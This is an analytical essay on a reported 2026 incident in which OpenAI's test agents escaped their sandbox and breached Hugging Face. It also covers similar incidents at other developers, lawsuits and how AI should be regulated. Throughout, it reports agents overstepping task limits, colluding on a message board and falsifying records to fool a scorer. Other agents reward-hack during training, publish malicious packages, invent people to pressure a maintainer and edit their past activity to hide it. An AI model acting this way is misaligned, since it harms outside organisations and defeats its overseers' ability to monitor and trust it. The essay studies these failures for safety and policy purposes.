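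In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues add that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. They deserve credit for mentioning the problem, but an investigator with legal powers would not face it.

We have a detailed independent account of what the agents wrote to one another, but almost no independent account of who at OpenAI decided what, or why. The facts about management come mainly from OpenAI. Its admissions are fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent embarrassing facts about itself, but it may have left out worse ones. Judging the causes by how much has been written about each would therefore overstate the agents' role.

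### Four things "main cause" can mean

People who argue about the main cause of the attack may be answering different questions. "Main cause" can mean a factor without which the harm would not have happened, one that explains why this case turned out differently from others, whatever would have been easiest to change, or something for which a person deserves blame. The model's capability, its propensity and OpenAI's conduct do not fit all four meanings equally well.

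**Each of the three factors was necessary for the attack.** A model that was bad at hacking could not have broken into Hugging Face, and a model that was good at hacking but kept to its instructions would not have tried. These agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. If OpenAI had stopped the evaluations on 27 June, or not resumed them on 7 July, this attack would not have happened either, though similar agents might have attacked somebody later. But many things that nobody would call the main cause were also necessary, such as the login credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally left in public and the agents used. Checking whether a factor was necessary can therefore rule out irrelevant factors, but it can't rank the rest.

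**It explains the difference.** Which factor explains the difference depends on what we compare the case with. A much weaker model taking the same test in the same sandbox would probably have failed its impossible tasks and stopped, so capability explains that difference. If we instead compare the July test with an imaginary one at a company that halted everything after the June alert, the models are the same and conduct explains the difference.

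The two models in the July test faced the same network and the same monitoring. OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to Sol and says it trained the model for persistence and collaboration. This suggests that the research model's propensities partly explain its larger part in the attack. But its 95 per cent share of the attackers is not enough to establish this, because the share also depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched and how long it let them run.

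A comparison of the agents suggests that the test itself helped cause the attack. Tasks that no model has solved made up 22 per cent of ExploitGym, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47). This may be partly because unsolved tasks kept agents busy for longer, as OpenAI also found that agents with more time to work were more likely to join in. The agents had much the same abilities whichever task they received, so capability does not explain why only some of them looked for a way to cheat.

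**It was the easiest to change.** OpenAI could have avoided the attack by not running the research model, and it stopped running the model in late July. But as a general policy, that would mean giving up whatever the company wanted from its most capable models.

Changing the propensity looks more promising. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the software and standing instructions from its products. That is a large improvement from an easy change, but some agents may still try to break out if enough of them are running. If 20,000 agents each have a 5 per cent chance of trying, about 1,000 will try, and a hundredfold reduction still leaves about 10. Those 10 may be enough to cause a similar attack if one succeeds and posts its method where others can read it.

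Stopping the test would have been easier still. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert and cannot conclusively call it a false alarm within 30 minutes are expected to pause the activity. The June responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the new rules would presumably have halted the run. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim deserves some caution, because it is easier to design a monitor for an attack one has already seen. Even so, pausing a test requires no scientific advance, and in this sense of "cause" OpenAI's conduct is the best candidate. Better procedures may not be enough for long, however, as the later "kill switch" failure that Robinson describes suggests.

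**Somebody is to blame for the attack.** We can blame people for building a capable model or for mishandling it, but it makes little sense to blame the model's skill at hacking. It makes about as little sense to blame its propensities, but OpenAI helped to produce those. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found in a review that this kind of probing increased over one of the research model's training runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during one run, but the more serious kind rose sharply.

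OpenAI discovered these patterns only when it looked back after the attack. This partly excuses the training, though OpenAI arguably should have looked sooner. The decision of 7 July is harder to excuse, because two days earlier staff had discovered an administrator-level takeover of an internal service. In the company's defence, it had rebuilt the service and blocked the routes it knew about, and the agents had to find a new one. But the test was meant to measure how good the models were at attacking software, so OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to expect them to find a weakness its own staff had missed.

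### Why the causes may have no shares

Dividing responsibility for the attack into percentages, such as 70 per cent for OpenAI's management and 30 per cent for the model, may not make sense if the causes worked together. The biologist Richard Lewontin explained why in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), a paper about genes and environment. If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can count the bricks each of them laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is no sensible way to say how much of the wall each of them built.

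In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober contrasts such cases with a particle subject to gravity and an electrical force. A physicist can calculate what each force would do alone and add the results, so it makes sense to ask how much each contributed. This method fails when one cause changes the effect of the other.

Suppose that a certain kind of accident does the following amounts of harm a year. The numbers are invented.

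| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak system** | 0 | 0 |
| **Strong system** | 1 | 10 |

How much of the 10 units of harm in the bottom right-hand corner we attribute to carelessness depends on which change we consider first. If we start with a careful developer and a weak system and make the system strong first, harm rises from 0 to 1. Making the developer careless then adds 9, so carelessness seems to account for 90 per cent of the harm. If we make the developer careless first, harm stays at 0, and making the system strong then adds all 10, so carelessness seems to account for none of it.

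We could average the two orders, which gives 5.5 units to capability and 4.5 to carelessness. That may be a fair way to split a bill, but it is a convention, and we would learn nothing more from it about how the accident happened. Removing each cause in turn doesn't solve the problem either. Replacing the careless developer removes 9 units and replacing the strong system removes 10, so the two reductions add up to 19, more than the total of 10.

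It is still possible to say which factor explains the differences in harm within a particular group of cases. In an industry where every system is strong, the differences all come from the developers, and they all come from the systems if every developer is careless. People who have watched the same companies release stronger and stronger models will therefore tend to notice capability, while people comparing companies with similar models will notice management, and both can be right about the cases they have in mind.

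The July attack fits this pattern at least roughly. The alarms would have mattered much less if the agents had been too weak to reach Hugging Face, and stopping the agents in June would have reduced the damage. Capability and conduct both contributed, and a larger role for one does not imply a smaller role for the other.

### Three readings of the attack

Nguyen and colleagues, who proposed the idea of AI model hazards, regard the attack as an ordinary operational failure. Their argument about blame is persuasive because it rests on warnings and decisions that OpenAI itself has described. Their view is also useful for working out what would have been easiest to change.

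Calling the attack "ordinary" is less convincing, because a neglected security fault does not usually involve faulty components recruiting one another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained records that agents had successfully falsified, though only in small trials. The falsification was aimed at the automatic scoring system, and the investigators found no sign in the agents' reasoning that they were trying to deceive people. Still, monitoring agents by reading transcripts depends on the transcripts being accurate, and a regulator who treated the attack as one more neglected security alert might miss this problem.

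Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, sees the attack as a major warning about the systems themselves. The report she co-wrote contains considerable evidence for that view. One agent with a large computing budget organised hundreds of others into teams, and at its busiest it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents invented mailboxes, rules for using shared equipment and, after a case of mistaken identity, a system of cryptographic signatures. Some recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own chance of passing the test, and one coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath".

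As instrumental convergence predicts, agents with hundreds of different tasks ended up seeking the same things, chiefly wider access and control over the records of what they had done. They were less attached to staying in existence than Bostrom's list might lead one to expect, but this is a weak counterexample because many of the volunteers had concluded that they could no longer pass and could help the others by failing. The agents wanted a pass mark, and none of their reasoning suggests that they wanted power over people.

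The organisation the agents built may also be less significant than it seems. OpenAI had trained them to cooperate, and they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Their coordination sometimes broke down into quarrels, and one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal. The investigators suspect that their AI assistants may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

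OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages that led other agents astray. But it also says that, at the scale of its training, it is difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. It wants its products to be persistent, and it trains its leading models to work in groups. Each of these conditions is common in OpenAI's work, so it is reasonable to doubt that the combination will remain rare.

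The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, treats the attack as both a security failure and a warning about the systems. We should expect it to be both if capability and organisational conduct interact. Nguyen and colleagues are mostly right about who should answer for the attack, and Cotra is right that it is worrying evidence about the agents. These claims conflict only if someone adds that the attack was nothing but bad management, or that no management could have prevented it.

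### A comparison of Astra and Sol

Researchers can use experiments to separate causes that are impossible to separate by studying a single accident. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. The institute switched off OpenAI's hacking classifiers and ran everything in simulation, so no real organisation was at risk. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against targets outside its task, without being asked to. Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent.

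The institute ran both tests, so a lapse in OpenAI's monitoring cannot explain the gap. The comparison is decent evidence that a newer model can be more dangerous than an older one under the same supervision. It does not show how much of the gap comes from capability, because a model must both try to attack and have the skill to succeed. Both models may have tried in 30 per cent of runs, with Astra succeeding in nearly all its attempts and Sol in about a fifth. The published figures would be about the same if both models succeeded whenever they tried, but Astra tried more often.

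Chance may also add considerable uncertainty. If each model had been run 48 times, for example, the percentages would correspond to 14 runs and 3. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by luck, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 15.

OpenAI's own test at Astra's launch gave the opposite ranking, with Sol often exceeding its authorised scope and Astra never doing so. OpenAI may have trained Astra further after giving the institute its version, which might explain the difference. The tests also put the models in different situations, and a model that has learned restraint in one may not show it in another. Citing only one of these results can make Astra look much safer or much more dangerous than Sol. Because OpenAI made both models, comparing them also doesn't show how a different company would have trained or supervised a model of Astra's ability.

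### What the official inquiries have found

So far, the official inquiries have produced more accusations than findings, nearly all of them about OpenAI's conduct. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 10 September that Republican Senator Josh Hawley had opened a Senate investigation. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to answer. Hawley thought it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

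A coalition of state attorneys general has made a similar complaint. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July without adequate safeguards. But OpenAI never released the research model, and the agents came from an internal test. The mistake matters because rules about putting products on the market might not have applied to this test.

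California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in an environment with exploitable weaknesses. In a statement carried by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

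That reply partly answers the claim that OpenAI's culture was uniquely bad. It is weaker as a defence to the lawsuit, because a whole industry can be careless and OpenAI could have prepared for a problem that everyone has identified.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, says that the company had made only 27 of these cases public. If the figures are right, the attack on Hugging Face was unusually severe but hardly an isolated event. However, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may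 have been minor. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI had run and what counted as losing control.

Eighty incidents could mean that OpenAI repeatedly failed to learn, or that its models have a persistent tendency that management has been unable to remove, so the number alone does not support one explanation over the others. To tell these apart, we would need to know whether incidents became rarer after OpenAI tightened its controls, allowing for how much more capable its models had become. The state says it has struggled to get that kind of detail. In its complaint, as quoted by Smalley, it accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation and of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

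California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tests its models, and that unsafe testing is a public nuisance whose potential harm outweighs its social value. IBTimes UK reports that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court might count violations differently. The state also wants the court to order the company to monitor its agents and secure its testing environments, which could matter much more than the penalties.

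To show that the attack was foreseeable, the state will want evidence that OpenAI knew, before it resumed testing on 7 July, how capable and persistent its models were. No court has yet ruled on any of this. If the case reaches the exchange of documents, it may produce the record of OpenAI's decisions that the outside investigators did not examine.

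## Whether it matters which developer builds the system

Who builds a system matters a great deal if some developers are safer than others and the difference lasts. It matters much less, and capability is the better guide to danger, if all developers fail in the same way or if a careless company can build the same system a few months after a careful one. If OpenAI is right that every major AI laboratory faces the problem California is suing it over, moving the most capable systems to another company might not make anyone much safer.

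### Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

After OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for cases in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. In each case Claude was trying to retrieve a flag in an exercise set up with Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

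The three incidents involved three models, which reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so it was available. The model needed an email address to register an account, and at one point it tried to raise money for a phone number. It had noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026. The third model, which Anthropic uses only for research,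 scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then realised the target was real and stopped.

Google and Meta had similar incidents in Irregular's test environments. Meta confirmed its incident to Fortune (2026) in August. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a model that Irregular had accidentally connected to the internet exploited a security flaw in another company's service. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

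| Developer | How the agents got out | What they did when the targets looked real | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exploited a previously unknown flaw | Continued | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI later identified its own agents |
| Anthropic | Open connection | One model continued, one decided it was in a simulation, one stopped | Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
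| Google | Open connection | Stopped, according to Google | The Wall Street Journal reported it |
| Meta | Open connection | Meta has not said | The Information reported it |

Anthropic thinks its own incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, and contrasts them with OpenAI's. They do differ in that Claude had an open connection and did not have to defeat any isolation, but this does not show whether it would have tried. Mythos 5's efforts to get an email address are hard to blame on a badly configured network, and Anthropic concedes that they fell short of ideal behaviour. In September the company disclosed a fourth case of a model hacking an outside system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*.

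### Why the counts cannot rank developers

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from sandboxes, while others made up results or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models.

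METR's *Progress Report* (2026) takes its incidents from public documents such as system cards, from companies' private reports and from cheating in METR's own tests. Companies that are more open will therefore supply more incidents, so the collection is more useful for showing what the companies have in common than for comparing them. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no egregious attempt by an agent to gain long-term power.

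The AI Security Institute produced a closer comparison by accident in July 2026, when it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. Its *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

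Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and OpenAI's Sol in 1 of its 35 (3 per cent). Counting runs is fairer than comparing the totals, which might suggest that Mythos 5 was eight or nine times as dangerous, but it still favours Sol. If the models were equally prone to misbehave and the runs were independent, Sol would have had at most one of the ten bad runs less than 2 per cent of the time.

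But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the agent believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, which would skew the comparison if one model had more of those runs than the other.

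In METR's test, by contrast, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tried in the same harness. Models from the same company also differ a good deal. Anthropic's three models each reacted differently to finding a real target, and in the institute's later simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks nearly five times as often as Sol. On this evidence, knowing who made a model is of rather little help in predicting how it will behave.

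### Shared technology or shared habits

Developers could be failing in similar ways because they use much the same technology, including rewards for completing tasks, or because they share bad habits, such as running hacking tests without checking the network or watching the agents.

Irregular's testing is the clearest case of a habit that developers share. Irregular told NPR, in a report carried by WUWM (2026), that Meta's incident was of the same nature as Anthropic's, and that the way onto the real internet was easy to find. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* (2026) quotes Irregular calling Google's incident "the same issue". As evidence of how securely developers run their tests, the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta are therefore close to one mistake, which all three customers failed to catch. Senator Blunt Rochester's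 office (2026) responded to Meta's disclosure by criticising the whole industry's testing norms and calling for federal standards.

Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the AI Security Institute has no product to sell and made similar mistakes. Nobody there was watching the challenge as it ran, and the institute noticed the trouble only when its general security monitoring picked up strange traffic. The institute says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Nobody there lowered their standards, but a practice that was tolerable with weaker systems became careless as the systems improved.

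Bad habits explain how most of the agents reached the outside world better than they explain what the agents did there. Models from four separate companies attacked real systems when they could. Part of this was obedience, since the agents were instructed to break into something and Anthropic stated in its prompt that nothing they could reach was real. Obedience explains the institute's case less well, because the agent tried to trick real people without being instructed to deceive anyone. In some runs, agents overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

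If companies' habits are mostly to blame, a careful company could soon become much safer than its competitors, because habits are fairly easy to change. It could, for example, tell agents which systems are off limits and watch them as they work. If the training methods are mostly to blame, care alone will not make a company much safer than its competitors until someone invents better methods. Gemini and Anthropic's newest model showed restraint, which is slight evidence that training can already help, but Anthropic warns that its three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

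### Whether carelessness loses in the market

A gap between careful and careless developers would last longer if the careless ones lost business. Narayanan and Kapoor think careless developers often do lose business, and use self-driving cars as their example. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman along the road after another driver had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Waymo expanded more cautiously and outlasted both.

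Yudkowsky and Soares offer two less comforting examples in *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's management knew about flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system and downplayed them, and two crashes killed 346 people. They point out that both companies are still giants in highly competitive industries. They are unsure whether a culture of clever corner-cutting has made either company less competitive, even after the settlements and bad publicity.

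Airbus overtook Boeing in annual deliveries in 2019 and stayed ahead for years, but Boeing is still building airliners. Its crashes killed far more people than Cruise or Uber did, so the amount of harm does not explain which businesses survived. Cruise had hardly any revenue and needed a permit that officials could withdraw. Boeing's customers had only one other large supplier, Airbus, which had a long waiting list. Volkswagen's pollution mostly harmed people who were not its customers, so they had no purchases to cancel.

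AI companies resemble Cruise in that many customers could switch to a competitor within days. In other respects they are more like Volkswagen. Hugging Face was harmed, but not because it had chosen a bad AI supplier, and the public learned of several incidents months after they happened. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how far companies could expand each round of testing. OpenAI, by contrast, launched tens of thousands of agents on its own computers within a few days.

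Even if the market punishes carelessness, it does so only after an accident. That is enough to improve an industry whose accidents are small and frequent, but it would be little use against a catastrophe. Volkswagen and Boeing also show that a company can lose an enormous amount of money for cutting corners and keep building the same kind of product.

### What a careful leader's restraint buys

Even the safest developer can protect people from a dangerous capability only until someone else has it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on hacking tasks. Open-weight models matter particularly because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back.

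A careful leading developer can withhold a system it has already built, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the institute's lag of four to seven months applied to that model, a comparable one would become available for anyone to download between early August and early November. The value of the delay depends on how people use it. If defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months, they will have repaired about 60 per cent after four months and 80 per cent after seven. If repairing half takes them a year, the figures fall to about 21 and 33 per cent.

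A leader can also slow its own development. If it is L months ahead and slows to a fraction r of its normal speed, while a follower continues at the leader's old speed, the follower catches up after L/(1 − r) months. A leader with a four-month lead loses it after four months if it stops completely, and after eight if it goes at half speed. In both cases, the world's most advanced system is then four months behind where it would otherwise have been. The leader can spread its restraint over a longer period, but the total delay is still L months.

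Three considerations suggest that restraint gains more time than this calculation implies. First, the calculation assumes that the follower does not need the leader. If open-weight developers train on the leader's outputs or copy its published methods, they will slow down when the leader does, and its restraint will gain more than four months. Second, the calculation assumes that the follower's benchmark scores reflect what its model can do, but the company may have tuned the model for those benchmarks. Third, the lag compares models that people can use, so it leaves out the time a leader's best system spends inside the company before release.

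Stopping may achieve less for a careful company if a careless company with closed models is closer behind it than the open-weight developers are. If the careless company is three weeks behind, it will take the lead three weeks after the careful one stops. Its system might still be less dangerous to the public than an open-weight model, because the company could limit who uses it, but the careless company would control what happened next.

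Programmers can fix many software flaws in four months, since they know how to repair a flaw once someone has pointed it out. The extra time helps less against a danger that nobody knows how to remove. If researchers need ten years to learn how to align a superintelligence, a company that gives them another four months has not changed much. Which developer builds the system therefore matters more for the dangers of 2026 than for the one that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.

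### The argument for staying at the frontier

Some developers conclude from the short lag that careful companies should keep up with the leaders rather than stop. They argue that if a careful company drops out, the others will build the same systems anyway, with weaker protections. The careful company would also lose access to the most capable models, which safety researchers need to study, the income that pays those researchers, and much of its influence on governments and competitors.

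In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause that had applied regardless of what its competitors did. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic's policy of pausing only if it has a significant lead is partly justified, because if a company with a tiny lead paused, its competitors would catch up almost immediately. But every company could adopt the same policy for the same reason. If three developers are level, none has a significant lead, so none will pause, even if all three would prefer that everyone stopped. Anthropic also has to judge for itself whether its lead is significant, at a time when pausing would be expensive.

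A careful company that stays at the frontier may reduce the overall risk or increase it, depending on how its presence affects other developers. Suppose a careless leader has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a careful leader has a 10 per cent chance, and the careful company has a one-in-three chance of leading if it stays. Its staying lowers the overall risk from 20 to about 17 per cent. But if the extra competition makes everybody hurry, and this adds five points to both figures, the risk rises to about 22 per cent. The careful company would then have made things worse, despite starting out twice as safe as its rivals. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but an argument for staying at the frontier has to account for the added hurry as well as the difference in care.

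Yudkowsky and Soares think a company that feels forced to charge ahead should be begging world leaders to stop the race. By September 2026 several people in the industry were doing something close to that. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. This is at least consistent with the case for staying at the frontier, since a company that stays because its competitors will not stop ought to welcome a rule that stops them all.

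### Amodei and Huang

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower growth in AI capabilities to give safety research time to catch up, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, opposed the idea. He says in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* that companies should go as fast as they can but never ship an unsafe product.

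Huang went further on Ezra Klein's podcast. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that the Hugging Face attack exposed two engineering problems: testers had not isolated the agents properly, and the agents had not learned which methods were off limits. Huang said that if the laboratories claim they cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Klein mentioned the letter in which more than 1,300 AI workers wrote that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. Huang replied that nobody was forcing companies to ship untested products, and Tom's Hardware quotes him calling them "companies with agency".

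Huang is right that competition does not make restraint impossible. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet. Amodei's better argument is that one company's restraint achieves little when others are close behind, and Huang's point about agency does not address it.

Huang's advice not to ship would have prevented none of the test incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, because none of them depended on a product release. His demand that laboratories contain their experiments or close applies to all of them. Taken literally, it is harsher than anything Amodei proposed, since agents from all four companies reached outside systems between April and July. Huang presumably expects the companies to meet his condition, because he regards containment as ordinary engineering.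 He told Klein that Nvidia spends about 80 per cent of its effort on checking its designs, while most laboratories spend 80 per cent on capability, and he expects the laboratories' balance to flip. More checking would surely help, but chip designers can check a chip against a detailed specification of what it should do, and nobody has written one for a language model.

Both men have a stake in the outcome. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that Huang can sell more chips if AI faces fewer restrictions, but also quotes Erik Gordon, a business professor who considers him a genuine techno-optimist. Nvidia now also owns Hugging Face, which gives Huang a reason to want laboratories to pay for the damage their agents do. On the other side, an antitrust lawsuit alleges that the companies' plans to slow down together are self-serving.

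In 2025, Huang had already accused Amodei of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* reports that Anthropic denied ever claiming this. Amodei's September 2026 proposal fits the denial better than the accusation, because it would slow Anthropic too.

In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*, Ruberry (2026) reports that Huang dismisses fears that AI threatens humanity's existence as a "distraction". His argument about containment doesn't depend on that claim, because a company that cannot control its experiments should stop them whether they threaten humanity or only other organisations' databases. Amodei and Huang agree that developers must be able to control what they build, but disagree about whether developers can do this while working at full speed and whether each company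 can be left to stop by itself.

The lag between the leading companies and other developers limits both proposals. If the leading companies all stopped for six months, and an open-weight developer four months behind carried on without their help, it would be ahead for the last two months. Closing the laboratories that cannot contain their agents would have the same result, unless the closures also included the developers about to catch up.

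## Whether the law should cover models, uses or companies

A government that wanted to slow the leading developers, or close those that cannot contain their agents, would have to define in law which companies it meant. The law could cover particular models, uses of AI or companies. *Model-based regulation* applies to systems with certain features, usually the use of a large amount of computing power in training, and suits people who think danger grows with capability. *Use-based regulation* applies to what people do with a system, such as deciding whom to hire, whichever model they use. It suits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that harm depends mostly on power and setting. *Entity-based regulation* applies to companies with certain features, such as a large research budget, and suits people who worry about developers' safety practices or corporate power.

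The duties a law imposes can concern something other than its trigger, which is the feature that brings someone under the law. For example, a law can use the size of a model to decide which companies it covers, and then require those companies to protect whistleblowers.

### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

The most common trigger for regulating a model is training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train it. Toner and Fist, policy researchers who ran workshops on the subject in 2023, explain that compute is fairly easy to measure and strongly correlated with capability, and that a high threshold exempts small companies because only rich ones can afford that much compute. Bullock and colleagues (2024) add in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. But they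 warn that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, think training compute is already failing as a proxy for what a model can do. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they discuss SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. O1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

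A rough calculation supports them. Researchers often estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token of training text. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite an estimate, which they say may be wrong, that o1-mini has about 100 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

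Models like o1 also do better when they run for longer before answering, but a training-compute threshold ignores the compute this takes and the number of copies running. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that dozens or hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model merely because each took less compute to train.

Even counting the operations is difficult. The law would have to specify whether a developer must include the computing it used for failed experiments or to generate artificial training data. It would also have to specify whether it covers a small successor built to a more efficient design that a large model invented. Lawmakers could answer these questions, but different states might answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to prefer whichever answer kept them below the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this with the American rule that financial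 institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large sums into smaller ones.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful models will soon pass any threshold set today, so a law that uses one is unlikely to miss all of the most dangerous systems. But as computing gets cheaper, the law gradually covers too many other models. SB 1047's final version tried to prevent this by covering only models that had also cost more than $100 million to train.

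### Triggers that name the danger

A law could cover any model that has a dangerous ability, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, instead of relying on proxies. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to investigate what their models can do. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its model has the forbidden ability, and that the resulting duties would cost $50 million. A thorough test would have an expected cost of $15 million plus the price of the test itself, and the developer could avoid the $15 million by testing badly.

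A regulator could require the tests, but it would still need another trigger to decide who must run them. This is a good reason to address dangerous capabilities in the law's duties rather than in its trigger. In a footnote, Ball and Ramakrishnan do allow that a law might add requirements for developers whose systems clearly show certain dangerous capabilities, provided lawmakers defined those capabilities cautiously.

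### Rules about uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan think use-based rules can burden far more people, even though such rules seem to leave developers free to experiment. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill considered in early 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that materially affected access to services or jobs. A small firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because the site's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement.

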